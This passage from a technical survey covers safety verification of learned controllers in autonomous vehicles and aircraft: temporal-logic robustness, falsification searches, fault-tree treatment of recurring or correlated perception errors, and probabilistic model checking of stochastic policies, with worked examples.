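The rules for "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators are the same as for space robustness. Rodionova and colleagues called the forward version "right" time robustness in 2021, but *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) calls it "left", after the direction in which the predicates can shift.

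In run 3, P is true at 5.0 seconds and B is true from 5.9 seconds onwards. The formula F[0,1.2] B, evaluated at 5.0, requires B to be true at some point between 5.0 and 6.2 seconds. At 6.2, B has been true for 0.3 seconds, which is the highest backward score in the window. The brake could therefore have engaged up to 0.3 seconds later and still met the deadline.

The margin is smaller if both events can move. Lindemann and colleagues define asynchronous time robustness as the largest τ such that every signal can shift independently by up to τ in either direction without changing whether the formula holds. In the worst case, the unsafe command comes τ earlier and the brake τ later, which increases the gap from 0.9 seconds to 0.9 + 2τ. The gap stays within 1.2 seconds if τ is at most 0.15 seconds, or one whole control step. Synchronous time robustness shifts all signals by the same amount,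 so the gap between P and B never changes. The score for G(P → F[0,1.2] B) is therefore infinite, however small the real margin is.

A designer also has to choose whether a plan should tolerate running early, running late or both. In a simulation by Rodionova and colleagues, an agent had to be in one zone at some step from 10 to 14 and in another at some step from 19 to 23. The plan with the greatest tolerance for running early could start ten steps early but had no tolerance for running late. The best plan for both directions tolerated running four steps early or late.

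A formula with a score of zero can be either true or false. The 2021 paper by Rodionova and colleagues includes a trace where the score is zero at two steps, but the formula is true at only one of them.

### An intersection where space and time disagree

Lindemann and colleagues compared the scores on a simulated T-intersection with three cars. A green car drives through the intersection at a speed of 15, and no other car may be within a distance of 15 while it is there. In scenario 1, the blue car passes first at a speed of 18 and the red car last at 12. In scenario 2, the red and blue cars swap speeds, so the red car passes first and the blue car last.

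| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Space robustness | 8.5 | 16.87 |
| Synchronous time robustness | infinite | infinite |
| Asynchronous time robustness | 10 steps | 8 steps |
| Violations with random start delays of up to 10 steps | 0 of 10,000 | 78 of 10,000 |
| Violations with random start delays of up to 12 steps | 57 of 10,000 | 404 of 10,000 |
| Violations with random errors in speed | 20 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 |

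Scenario 2 keeps the cars farther apart, but scenario 1 tolerates more delay. When each car started up to 10 or 12 steps early or late, scenario 1 was clearly safer, as the asynchronous score predicts. When the starts were on time but the speeds varied, scenario 2 was safer. Time robustness covers shifts of a whole trajectory but not a car that gradually falls behind, so the right score depends on which disturbance an engineer expects.

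Asynchronous scores also take more computation. To test shifts of up to 10 steps in each direction, the synchronous score needs at most 21 shifted versions of the trace. With three cars that shift independently, the asynchronous score may need 21³, or 9,261.

### Falsification

Falsification uses robustness to search for failures. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding a starting state and an input signal for which the simulated system violates an STL formula. The search runs the simulator, calculates the robustness, and changes the inputs to lower it until it is negative. Because robustness is calculated with minimums and maximums and the simulator is complex, robustness is not a smooth function of the inputs and has many local minima. Most methods therefore compare the robustness of different inputs without calculating gradients.

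Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, do use gradients, by learning a model of the system first. Their test system is a simulated magnet that floats above a coil, and a neural network controls the current to move the magnet to a target height. The search chooses how the target changes over time. It has five steps:

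1. Run the system once with a random target signal.
2. Train a neural network to predict how the height changes.
3. Convert the network into a short mathematical expression.
4. Use the expression to calculate the target signal with the lowest robustness.
5. Run the real system with that signal. If it does not violate the requirement, add the new trace to the data and return to step 2.

Step 4 replaces each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation. For the maximum of values a₁ to aₘ, it is

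(1/k) log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ))

Kötz and colleagues set k to 2. With ten equal values, the approximation then exceeds the true maximum by log(10)/2, or about 1.15, which is large for a target that ranges from 1 to 3. Both this error and errors in the learned model can produce false violations, which Step 5 removes.

The first two requirements concern settling. If the magnet is off target by more than a tolerance, then within two seconds it must start a period of at least one second within the tolerance. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the target in the first requirement, and 0.005 plus 4 per cent in the second. Under the third, three conditions on the first three seconds must all hold. Kötz and colleagues ran their method ten times on each requirement, with at most ten repetitions of the search loop per run. The figures for the other tools come from a 2024 competition, in the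 category where each tool could choose its own form of input signal.

| Requirement | Kötz and colleagues: runs with a violation | Average experiments | FReaK: runs with a violation | Average experiments | Other tools that never found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 | none |
| 4 per cent | 10 of 10 | 2.4 | 10 of 10 | 30.9 | 3 |
| Three conditions | 6 of 10 | 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 192.3 | 5 |

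The violating signals for the first two requirements changed the target so often that the magnet had no time to settle. An engineer might improve the controller or limit how quickly the target may change.

Kötz and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer experiments than tools that do not model the system's dynamics. On the 4 per cent requirement, one such tool, ForeSee, needed about 960 experiments on average and succeeded in six of ten runs. The advantage is smaller on the first requirement, where the best of these tools, Moonlight, needed about 27. FReaK, which also learns a model, needed fewer experiments than the new method on that requirement and was more reliable on the third. Kötz and colleagues did not rerun the other tools and tested only this one system.

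### Searching for failures of a neural driver

When a controller steers by camera, a search cannot choose its images freely, because each image depends on where the car has already driven. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, therefore search over environments and let a simulator produce the images. Their car follows a winding track and must reach the end without hitting any of three obstacles. They trained its neural controller by reinforcement learning until its performance appeared to stop improving.

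Elimelech and colleagues' method, meta-planning, builds a tree of test environments. Each new environment is an earlier one with some obstacles moved. If the car's sensors detect the change only halfway along the track, the simulator reuses the first half of the old drive and simulates only the rest. The tree grows towards environments in which the car came close to a collision. They ran each algorithm 20 times and counted the environments and controller decisions it needed to find a failure.

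| Algorithm | Environments tested | Controller decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Meta-planning without guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| Best version of meta-planning | 89 | 4,524 |

The best version needed about 60 per cent fewer decisions than random sampling. Much of the saving came from reusing drives, since even the version without guidance saved 38 per cent. The genetic algorithm tested slightly more environments than random sampling, even though it used the distance to a collision as guidance.

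None of these algorithms used the robustness of the full specification, which Elimelech and colleagues found was not well defined for this task. They used the distance to a collision instead, which works for obstacles but would not help find a late brake. Random sampling also gives an estimate of how often the controller fails. Finding one failure in about 182 random environments suggests a failure rate of roughly 0.5 per cent. A guided search favours dangerous environments, so its results do not give such an estimate without correction.

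### Progress that the score hides

The minimum in a robustness score can hide progress towards a failure. Suppose the car has to stay in its lane and keep clear of the car ahead. It is 0.4 metres from the edge of the lane and 12 metres from the car ahead, so the robustness is 0.4. If the search finds a situation in which the gap shrinks to 2 metres, the robustness is still 0.4, so the score does not guide the search further in that direction.

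Differences in units make this worse. If one part of the formula concerns engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute and another concerns distance in metres, the distance will usually determine the minimum. Kötz and colleagues call this the scale problem and mention that ForeSee addresses it by searching the parts separately. Elimelech and colleagues warn that optimisation can perform much worse on requirements with several parts.

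When a requirement joins two parts with "and", violating either part violates the whole, so an analyst can run a separate search for each. A requirement that uses "or" cannot be split this way because a violation has to break both parts in the same run. The fallback requirement contains an implicit "or", since at every step either the command must be safe or the brake must engage within 1.2 seconds. A search has to find a run in which the controller issues an unsafe command and the brake then fails to engage in time.

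Space robustness helps little with the second task. If the search increases the load on the computer and the brake engages after 1.1 seconds instead of 0.9, the pressure score remains at 15 bar. But the backward time robustness falls from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds, and the search can use this drop as a sign that more load may lead to a failure.

### When the search finds nothing

A violating trace proves that the simulated system can fail, and engineers can study it. A search that finds no violation is much weaker evidence that the system cannot fail. On the 4 per cent requirement for the magnet, three tools found no violation in ten runs each, but two others found one in every run. An engineer who had used only one of the first three could easily have concluded that the controller was safe.

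Even a good search can miss violations. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used test formulas chosen so that one standard search method found a violation in 55 to 90 per cent of runs, which means it missed an existing violation in the other 10 to 45 per cent. Repeating the search helps, since at a success rate of 55 per cent, five independent runs would all miss the violation only about 2 per cent of the time. But this calculation requires the success rate, which is unknown for a new controller because nobody knows whether there is a violation to find.

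## Errors that recur or come in runs

A search can show that a policy sometimes issues unsafe commands. To include such an error in a fault tree, an analyst also has to treat it as a basic event and state how often it happens. Engineers designed basic events for parts that break and stay broken, but a policy can make an error for one control step, recover, and make it again a minute later. How often errors recur and how long each lasts can change the calculated probability of a failure by a factor of several hundred.

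### Why a policy error is a poor basic event

A neural network can miss a pedestrian without being broken. If it is deterministic, it makes the same error whenever it receives the same image. The error ends when the image changes, for instance because the pedestrian steps out of a shadow, and it can return when a similar image appears.

The usual remedies for broken parts therefore do little about policy errors. A test before each journey finds a stuck valve, but it finds a policy error only if it includes an image that triggers one. Replacing the network with an identical copy leaves the error in place. Running three copies and taking a majority vote protects against one broken processor, but all three copies produce the same wrong output for the same image.

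Repairable fault trees come closer to modeling recurring errors, because their basic events can end. In *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), failures and repairs can follow any probability distribution, a "repair box" determines which broken element is repaired next, and repairs propagate up the tree as failures do. *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019) defines their gates, including the PAND gate, as small state machines that exchange signals.

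An analyst could treat the end of an unsafe command as a repair. If the first unsafe command ends before the monitor breaks down, the next one comes after M, in the order the PAND gate requires. But the "repair time" would depend on the road and the car's speed, because a change in the scene ends the error.

### The failure probability of a deterministic network

On any given image, a deterministic network is either always right or always wrong, so it may seem to have no failure probability. Pai finds the element of chance in the inputs. If Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, then

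Pr(error) = Σ Pr(x) e(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The failure probability is thus the frequency of inputs on which the network errs. (A policy that draws its actions at random adds a separate source of chance.)

The failure probability depends on both the network and its operating conditions. Suppose a network misses every pedestrian in images with a low sun and none in other images. If 2 per cent of the images have a low sun, its failure probability is 0.02. For a commuter who drives west every evening, the share might be 30 per cent, and the same network's failure probability would be 0.3. Pai therefore requires a careful description of the operating conditions and warns that the probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

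Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so engineers estimate the failure probability from the error rate on test images. Pai uses a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many independent images they need:

number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the estimate and the true value, and δ is the permitted probability of a larger difference. For ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the bound gives a sample size of 26,393 images. A camera that takes ten images a second collects that many in 44 minutes, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a 44-minute drive provides far fewer independent samples.

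### Errors that recur after the monitor has failed

The PAND calculation for the running example counted only the policy's first unsafe command as its failure. Suppose unsafe commands recur at a constant rate of 0.001 per hour, and the monitor catches every one until it breaks down, which happens at a rate of 0.0001 per hour. A crash within 1,000 hours then requires at least one unsafe command after the breakdown, whether or not there were earlier ones.

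If the monitor breaks down at time m, 1,000 − m hours remain. The probability of at least one unsafe command in that time is 1 − e^(−0.001(1000 − m)). Weighing this by the probability density of a breakdown at m gives

∫₀¹⁰⁰⁰ 0.0001 e^(−0.0001m) (1 − e^(−0.001(1000 − m))) dm

= (1 − e^−0.1) − (1/9)(e^−0.1 − e^−1)

= 0.0952 − 0.0597 = 0.0355

or about 0.036. The latched PAND gate gives about 0.026 and the static AND gate about 0.060. The PAND gate leaves out drives in which the monitor catches an unsafe command, breaks down, and then lets a later one through. The AND gate includes those, but it also counts drives in which the last unsafe command comes before the breakdown.

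The sequence enforcer also gave 0.036, although it models the car incorrectly. The two figures agree because unsafe commands occur at a constant rate, so the wait for the next one after the breakdown does not depend on how many came before. Ghadhab and colleagues used similar reasoning when they chose a sequence enforcer for repeated hardware faults.

At higher error rates, the PAND gate becomes seriously misleading. The monitor's failure rate and the 1,000 hours are the same in each row:

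| Policy errors per hour | AND | Latched PAND | Recurring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.0099 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.0001 | 0.095 |

With the PAND gate, a car with a worse policy appears safer, because the gate counts only the first error, and the more often the policy errs, the more likely that error is to come while the monitor still works. If the policy errs once an hour, the PAND gate understates the risk by a factor of about 950, while the simple AND gate is almost exactly right. For errors that recur, an analyst should therefore use the condition "any P while M", as in the formula F(M and P), and calculate its probability from the rate of all errors.

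### Runs of errors

Successive camera images show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian in the next. A constant error rate does not account for this, because it also implies that one error does not make the next more likely.

Suppose a detector misses an object in 10 per cent of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of five misses starting at a given frame is

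0.1⁵ = 0.00001

If a miss follows a miss 80 per cent of the time, it is

0.1 × 0.8⁴ = 0.041

The overall miss rate is 10 per cent in both cases, but five misses in a row are about 4,100 times as likely in the second. The other figures below follow from the same assumptions:

| | Independent frames | 80% chance of a miss after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a miss after a hit | 10% | 2.2% |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
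| Runs of five or more per hour, at ten frames a second | 0.3 | 295 |

The second column describes a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such chains to real recordings. They ran an open-source driving system's perception software on 1,000 street scenes, each 20 seconds long, and compared its output with hand-labelled objects. They estimated the probability that a missed object is missed again as the fraction of transitions from a miss that led to another miss. They made separate estimates for different zones around the car and for four levels of visibility, because distant or half-hidden objects are harder to detect.

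The recordings have labels only twice a second, so a chain fitted to them cannot represent gaps much shorter than half a second. Such a chain also assumes that a run of ten misses is no more likely to continue than a run of one. If the cause persists, such as an unusual vehicle that the network never recognises, real runs can be longer than the chain predicts.

### The sign detector: a count of twelve images

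Pai's study of the "No Entry" sign detector in an aircraft emergency braking system shows how a safety objective for the whole aircraft becomes a requirement on single images. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor, for which aviation guidance allows one occurrence in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment allots failures to confirm a sign a rate of 4 in 10,000 flights. It assumes an average of two signs per flight, so it halves this rate to get the limit of 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

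The software needs six hits, in any order, among the network's last twelve answers, which Pai calls the detection vector. If p is the probability of a miss on each image, the probability that a sign goes unconfirmed is

Pr(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The formula reaches the limit at p = 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin.

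The confirmation threshold matters as much as the network. By the same formula, a threshold of five hits would allow a miss rate of about 0.17, and a threshold of seven only about 0.08. A lower threshold also makes it easier to confirm a sign that isn't there, a problem Pai leaves to later work. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues, in an earlier study of the system, used a less exact formula to choose a threshold of five and a maximum miss rate of 0.19. With the formula above, those values give about 4 in 10,000, twice the limit.

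The formula assumes that the twelve answers are independent, but Pai states that they are not. The images are correlated because they come from one camera on one approach to one sign. Although the network has no memory of earlier images, its answers are correlated too, because similar images tend to produce similar answers. Pai defends using the assumption to define requirements but rules it out for checking them. Engineers have to test the finished system on real image sequences, with the correlations left in.

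That restriction is essential. If misses follow the Markov chain above, with the same miss rate of 10 per cent, the probability of seven or more misses in twelve images is about 0.057. This is more than 1,000 times the result for independent images and almost 300 times the limit. With runs this long, the network could miss a sign in only about one image in 2,600 and still meet the limit.

A network can meet the requirement of one miss in ten images and still fail to confirm far too many signs. Pai describes random misses as the tolerable worst case because they lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, but this does not hold for the miss rate alone. The requirements also include the limit of 2 in 10,000, so a test on real sequences against the whole list would expose the problem, while a test that measured only the share of missed images would not.

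### The emergency brake: missed deadlines in a fault tree

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, include lateness among the errors in the tree. Their simulated car has a camera and a neural network that detects vehicles and pedestrians. A second network monitors the images for conditions unlike the training data, in this case heavy rain. Either network can trigger the brake. The two networks share one small graphics processor and must finish within 250 milliseconds, after which the system discards any unfinished work and does not brake.

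Without the monitor, the top event "no braking although there is a hazard" has a simple tree:

no braking = detector misses the object OR detector misses its deadline

The two basic events exclude each other, because a detector that has not finished has produced no output, so the probability of the top event is the sum of their probabilities. With the monitor, the car fails to brake only if the monitor also gives no warning, either because it detects nothing unusual or because it is late. A second top event covers unnecessary braking. Yuhas and Easwaran define risk as the sum of the probabilities of the two top events, with failure to brake weighted three times as heavily.

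The tree helps designers choose between accuracy and speed. A larger image makes an object easier to detect but takes longer to process. In the best design without a monitor, the detector used images of 192 by 192 pixels and the risk was 0.634. Adding the monitor and reducing the images to 160 by 160 pixels lowered the risk to 0.210, with about the same load on the processor. Yuhas and Easwaran call this a reduction of 42.3 per cent, but that is the absolute difference, and the relative reduction is about 67 per cent. Extending the deadline to 333 milliseconds did not lower the risk further, as the best design then had a risk of 0.274. No design they tried met a 200-millisecond deadline within the processor's capacity.

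The analysis includes some dependence within a frame. Because the networks share a processor, one can delay the other, and Yuhas and Easwaran measured how often each missed its deadline when both were running. They assume independence between frames but acknowledge as a limitation that this is unrealistic, since each braking decision affects what the camera sees next and the weather hardly changes from one image to the next.

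Pai assumes independence only to set requirements, which engineers must then check without that assumption. Yuhas and Easwaran assume it in the calculation that selects the design, so a different design could be better once runs are considered. They also calculate risk for one frame at a time, while the car's safety depends on several. Suppose the system runs at four frames a second and fails to respond to a hazard in 10 per cent of frames. It would fail for four frames in a row, or one second, about once in 10,000 times if frames are independent, but about once in 20 if a failure follows a failure 80 per cent of the time. The tree gives the same result in both cases.

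Real-time engineers write limits on repeated deadline misses as (m, K) constraints, which allow at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive executions. *SAW* (2020), a tool for checking the safety of real-time systems, uses this notation. It also works for missed detections. Pai's rule that seven misses in twelve images are too many corresponds to (6, 12), which still permits six misses in a row. To rule out three in a row, an engineer can add (2, 3), which allows at most two misses in any three consecutive images.

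### Evidence that the length of a gap matters

Several driving studies suggest that the length of an interruption in detection affects safety more than the share of missed frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an earlier study by Piazzoni's group, varied interruption length and detection rate separately while a simulated car followed another vehicle. Interruption length had a much greater effect on whether the car avoided a collision. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the interruptions were short enough.

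Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured how a gap in detection affects braking. In simulated highway driving, when the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The car collided in 27.3 per cent of runs, compared with none when detection was normal. The gap still had an effect after detection returned, because the controller treated the vehicle as a new object and restarted its estimate of the danger. The 0.4-second threshold applies to this simple rule-based controller at highway speed and is not a general limit.

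Some systems can compensate for a short run of errors. In a case study of a car that stops braking because it no longer detects the vehicle ahead, *The missing link* (2021) finds that a dangerous interruption requires at least 14 missed detections. But two separate groups of nine, 18 in total, are harmless because the tracking software compensates for each group. The study still treats every sequence with 14 or more misses as a crash, because a count is easier to calculate than the exact pattern. This simplification can only overstate the risk.

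Counting frames can also distort an estimate of how often a car will crash. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. They note that over 1,000 frames, one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses both give an error rate of 0.5, although the two are very different in practice.

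In 1.4 hours of recordings used by Oboril and colleagues, a research-grade detector had three severe misses that covered 17 frames in total. They count each frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper misprints the unit as errors per second) and an average of 0.4 hours between collisions under worst-case assumptions. Counting each miss once gives about 2.1 errors per hour and an average of 2.4 hours between collisions under the same assumptions. Neither calculation accounts for how long the misses lasted, which was 1.1 seconds on average. They plan to include duration in later work.

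*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that, when it needs to brake, either detects the hazard at once or overlooks it for a random time and then detects it late. In fast driving between intersections, the car leaves the "overlooked" state at a rate of 4,500 per hour, an average delay of 0.8 seconds. In slow driving through an intersection, the rate is 1,225 per hour, an average delay of 2.9 seconds. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, 61 per cent of those in fast driving last longer than 0.4 seconds.

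In one set of experiments with this model, changing the accident rate after a late detection barely changed the results, which depended mainly on failures of the driving policy after timely detection. But Popov and colleagues assumed that the car overlooks at most one hazard in 10,000 and that no accident happens before it detects the hazard. The result therefore does not contradict the collisions that Ganiuly and colleagues found, which show what can happen once a gap has occurred.

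False detections can also persist. In an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the software tracked a nonexistent object about 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The study uses separate measures for the unnecessary braking such an error causes and the hardest braking a missed object would require.

### Choosing a count, a run or a gap length

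These cases require different temporal conditions. A count condition is the repetition condition described earlier, and it does not depend on the order of the errors. A run condition limits the number of errors in a row. A gap condition is a duration condition on the time without a correct detection.

| Case | What makes the errors dangerous | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pai's sign detector | Seven or more misses in twelve images, in any order | Count |
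| Yuhas and Easwaran's emergency brake | Several frames in a row in which neither network triggers the brake | Run |
| Interrupted braking in *The missing link* | At least 14 misses, too close together for the tracker to compensate | Run, with a count as a cautious substitute |
| Lead vehicle lost in Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation | More than 0.4 s without detection | Gap length |
| Severe misses in Oboril and colleagues' recordings | The time each miss lasts | Gap length |
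| Overlooked hazards in Popov and colleagues' model | The time until late detection | Gap length |

Gaps are the easiest of these patterns to express in temporal logic. If L means that there is a vehicle ahead and D means that the software detects it, F G[0,0.4] (L and not D) describes a gap of at least 0.4 seconds. A run of three misses is F(N and X N and X X N), where N means a miss in the current frame. The operators used so far cannot count, so writing "at least seven misses in these twelve images" directly requires an "or" over all 792 ways to choose seven images.

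A run of missed frames corresponds to a set gap in seconds only if the frame rate is fixed. At ten frames a second, five misses in a row leave 0.6 seconds between the detections before and after them. At four frames a second, a single miss leaves half a second. An engineer who replaces the camera or the processor therefore has to recalculate a limit in frames, but a limit in seconds still applies if the car's speed and brakes are unchanged.

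## Random and unknown policy choices

When a policy draws its actions at random, the brake can engage in time on one drive and too late on the next. A temporal logic formula is still true or false for each trace. The car, however, now has a probability of violating it, and a requirement has to state how high that probability may be. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write such a requirement as

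Pr(the trace satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

where φ is the formula and δ is the permitted probability of a violation, for example 1 in 10,000. In their model, random disturbances have no upper limit, so demanding that every possible trace satisfy the formula would be too strict.

### How often the policy draws

Suppose the chance of an unsafe command is 0.001 in each control step, and a drive lasts one minute, or 600 steps. If the policy makes a fresh, independent draw in every step, the probability of at least one unsafe command is

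1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.45

Now suppose the policy draws only once, at the start, and one time in 1,000 it picks a driving style that is unsafe throughout. The chance of an unsafe command in any given step is still 0.001, but so is the chance of at least one during the drive. A policy that draws ten actions at a time falls between the two (assuming that a bad draw makes all ten unsafe):

| The policy draws | Draws per drive | At least one unsafe command | Unsafe for ten steps in a row |
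|---|---|---|---|
| in every step | 600 | 45% | practically 0 |
| every ten steps | 60 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| once per drive | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three policies issue 0.6 unsafe commands per drive on average, so counting unsafe commands alone does not distinguish them. Which policy is most dangerous depends on the temporal condition. Drawing in every step is the most dangerous if a single unsafe command can cause a crash, but the safest if the car leaves its lane only after a full second of unsafe steering.

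### From a policy to a Markov chain

Real policies react to their surroundings, so an analyst needs a model of both. A Markov decision process (MDP) models the surroundings. It has a set of states with one start state, a set of actions, and labels listing the statements that are true in each state. It also gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It does not specify which action comes next.

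A policy fills this gap with π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Only chance then remains, and the result is the induced Markov chain, with transition probabilities

T_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s, a, s′)

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) illustrates the formula with an agent that moves between four positions. In position A, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to position B with probability 0.2. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

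*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that builds such chains for neural policies. The tool begins in the start state, gets the network's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then calculates probabilities on the finished chain. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons does not limit it.

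The original tool treated a policy that samples its actions as if it always took the likeliest one. Gross and Spieker instead include every action with a probability above zero, and they compared the two approaches on the same trained networks:

| Game | Event | Likeliest action | Sampled actions | States in each chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | Reaches the other side | 0.70 | 0.70 | 123 and 496 |
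| Avoiding two moving obstacles | Collision in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 and 15,625 |
| Climbing a wall | Collision at any time | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 and 40,960 |

In the climbing game, the network never hits a falling object if it always takes its most likely action, but it is certain to hit one if it samples its actions. The second result may sound worse than it is, because the query has no time limit. If play can continue forever and always carries some small risk, a collision is certain eventually. Even so, an analyst has to check a policy in the form the car will use.

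### Probabilities of ordered events

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) combines temporal operators with limits on probability. Its probability operator is usually written P, but here it is Pr because P already stands for an unsafe command. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a goal without colliding:

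Pr≥0.99[(not collision) U goal]

A chain satisfies this property if it has at least a 99 per cent probability of reaching the goal before any collision. Writing Pr=? in place of the limit makes Storm return the probability. "Any unsafe command while the monitor is down" becomes Pr=?[F(M and P)], if the state records whether the monitor has failed.

The formulas inside a PCTL path operator have to be true or false in a single state. The earlier formula for "M before the first P", (not P) U (M and not P and F P), breaks this rule because it contains "eventually P", which depends on the rest of the trace. The formula for a late brake breaks it too. An analyst can solve the problem by adding an automaton, a small state machine that reads the labels of each step and remembers what has happened so far:

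| Automaton state | If M occurs without P | If P occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither yet | go to "M first" | go to "P first" |
| M first | stay | go to "M, then P" |
| M, then P | stay | stay |
| P first | stay | stay |

Each state in the product of the chain and the automaton is a pair, such as "30 metres from the pedestrian, M first". The chain determines the probabilities, and the automaton updates the second part of the pair. The order condition is true once that part becomes "M, then P", so Storm only needs to calculate the probability of reaching such a state.

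Suppose that in each step of a 600-step drive, the monitor breaks down (M) with probability 0.0001 and the policy issues an unsafe command (P) with probability 0.001, all independently. The product reaches "M, then P" with probability 0.012. The query F(M and P) gives about 0.015 because it also counts unsafe commands after the first.

Checking a deadline requires a larger automaton. To check that the brake engages within 1.2 seconds of every unsafe command, the automaton has to count the steps since the oldest unanswered command. With steps of 0.1 seconds this takes 14 states, so a chain of 10,000 states can grow to 140,000. To check Pai's rule that seven misses in twelve images are too many, a direct automaton has to track which of the last eleven images the network missed, which takes up to 2¹¹, or 2,048, states. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification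 of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system.

### Chance and ignorance

These calculations treat the probability of an unsafe command as known. If an analyst knows only that it lies between 0.0005 and 0.002 per step, then with independent draws the probability of at least one unsafe command in 600 steps lies between

1 − 0.9995⁶⁰⁰ = 0.26 and 1 − 0.998⁶⁰⁰ = 0.70

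More testing can narrow this interval because its width comes from ignorance, but the 45 per cent in the earlier example comes from chance, so the analyst could not predict from any amount of testing whether the next drive will be one of the unlucky ones. Replacing the interval with its midpoint of 48 per cent would hide this difference, since nothing in the data makes the midpoint more likely than either end.

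An analyst may also be unsure whether the draws are independent:

| What the analyst knows | Probability of at least one unsafe command |
|---|---|
| 0.001 per step, independent draws | 45% |
| 0.0005 to 0.002 per step, independent draws | 26% to 70% |
| 0.001 per step, dependence unknown | 0.1% to 60% |
| 0.0005 to 0.002 per step, dependence unknown | 0.05% to 100% |
| Nothing | 0% to 100% |

The lowest value in the third row comes from a policy that draws once per drive, and the highest from one that never issues two unsafe commands on the same drive, so that the 600 small probabilities add up. Not knowing the dependence between commands widens the range more than a fourfold uncertainty about the rate does.

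Model checkers can represent unknown probabilities separately from randomness. In an interval Markov chain, each transition has a lowest and a highest probability, and the checker calculates the lowest and highest probability of a violation. Gross and Spieker describe a method by Bacci and Parker that groups similar states and uses intervals in an MDP to cover the slight differences in the policy's action probabilities within each group.

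If nothing is known about the policy, the analyst can leave the choices in the MDP open and calculate the lowest and highest probability of an event over all policies. For the unsafe command itself, these are 0 and 1, since one policy might never issue it and another might always issue it. For other events, the environment can narrow this range. In one of Gross's test environments, a frozen lake with holes, the agent often slips sideways, and even the best policy reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.82.

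*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies both approaches to a model of sepsis treatment in intensive care. The model is small enough to check over all policies, and the results for the trained policy agree with the best-case and worst-case bounds.

### Policies with memory

The induced chain requires a memoryless policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Many neural policies are not memoryless. A recurrent network, for example, summarises earlier observations in a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next. Two cars in the same position can then have different action probabilities because one of them detected a pedestrian two seconds ago.

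Action chunks cause the same difficulty, because in the middle of a chunk the next action depends on a draw the policy made several steps earlier. For the policy that draws ten actions at a time, an analyst who treated each action as an independent draw would calculate a 45 per cent chance of an unsafe command, when the true figure is 5.8 per cent. For ten unsafe steps in a row, the same mistake would give practically zero instead of 5.8 per cent, which is far more dangerous because it underestimates the risk.

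Adding the memory to the state makes the process memoryless again. For a chunked policy, this means adding the queue of waiting actions, as with pending outputs. With three possible actions and four actions per chunk, the queue holds zero to three actions and can take 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 forms, so the model can grow by a factor of 40. With ten actions per chunk, the factor is 29,524.

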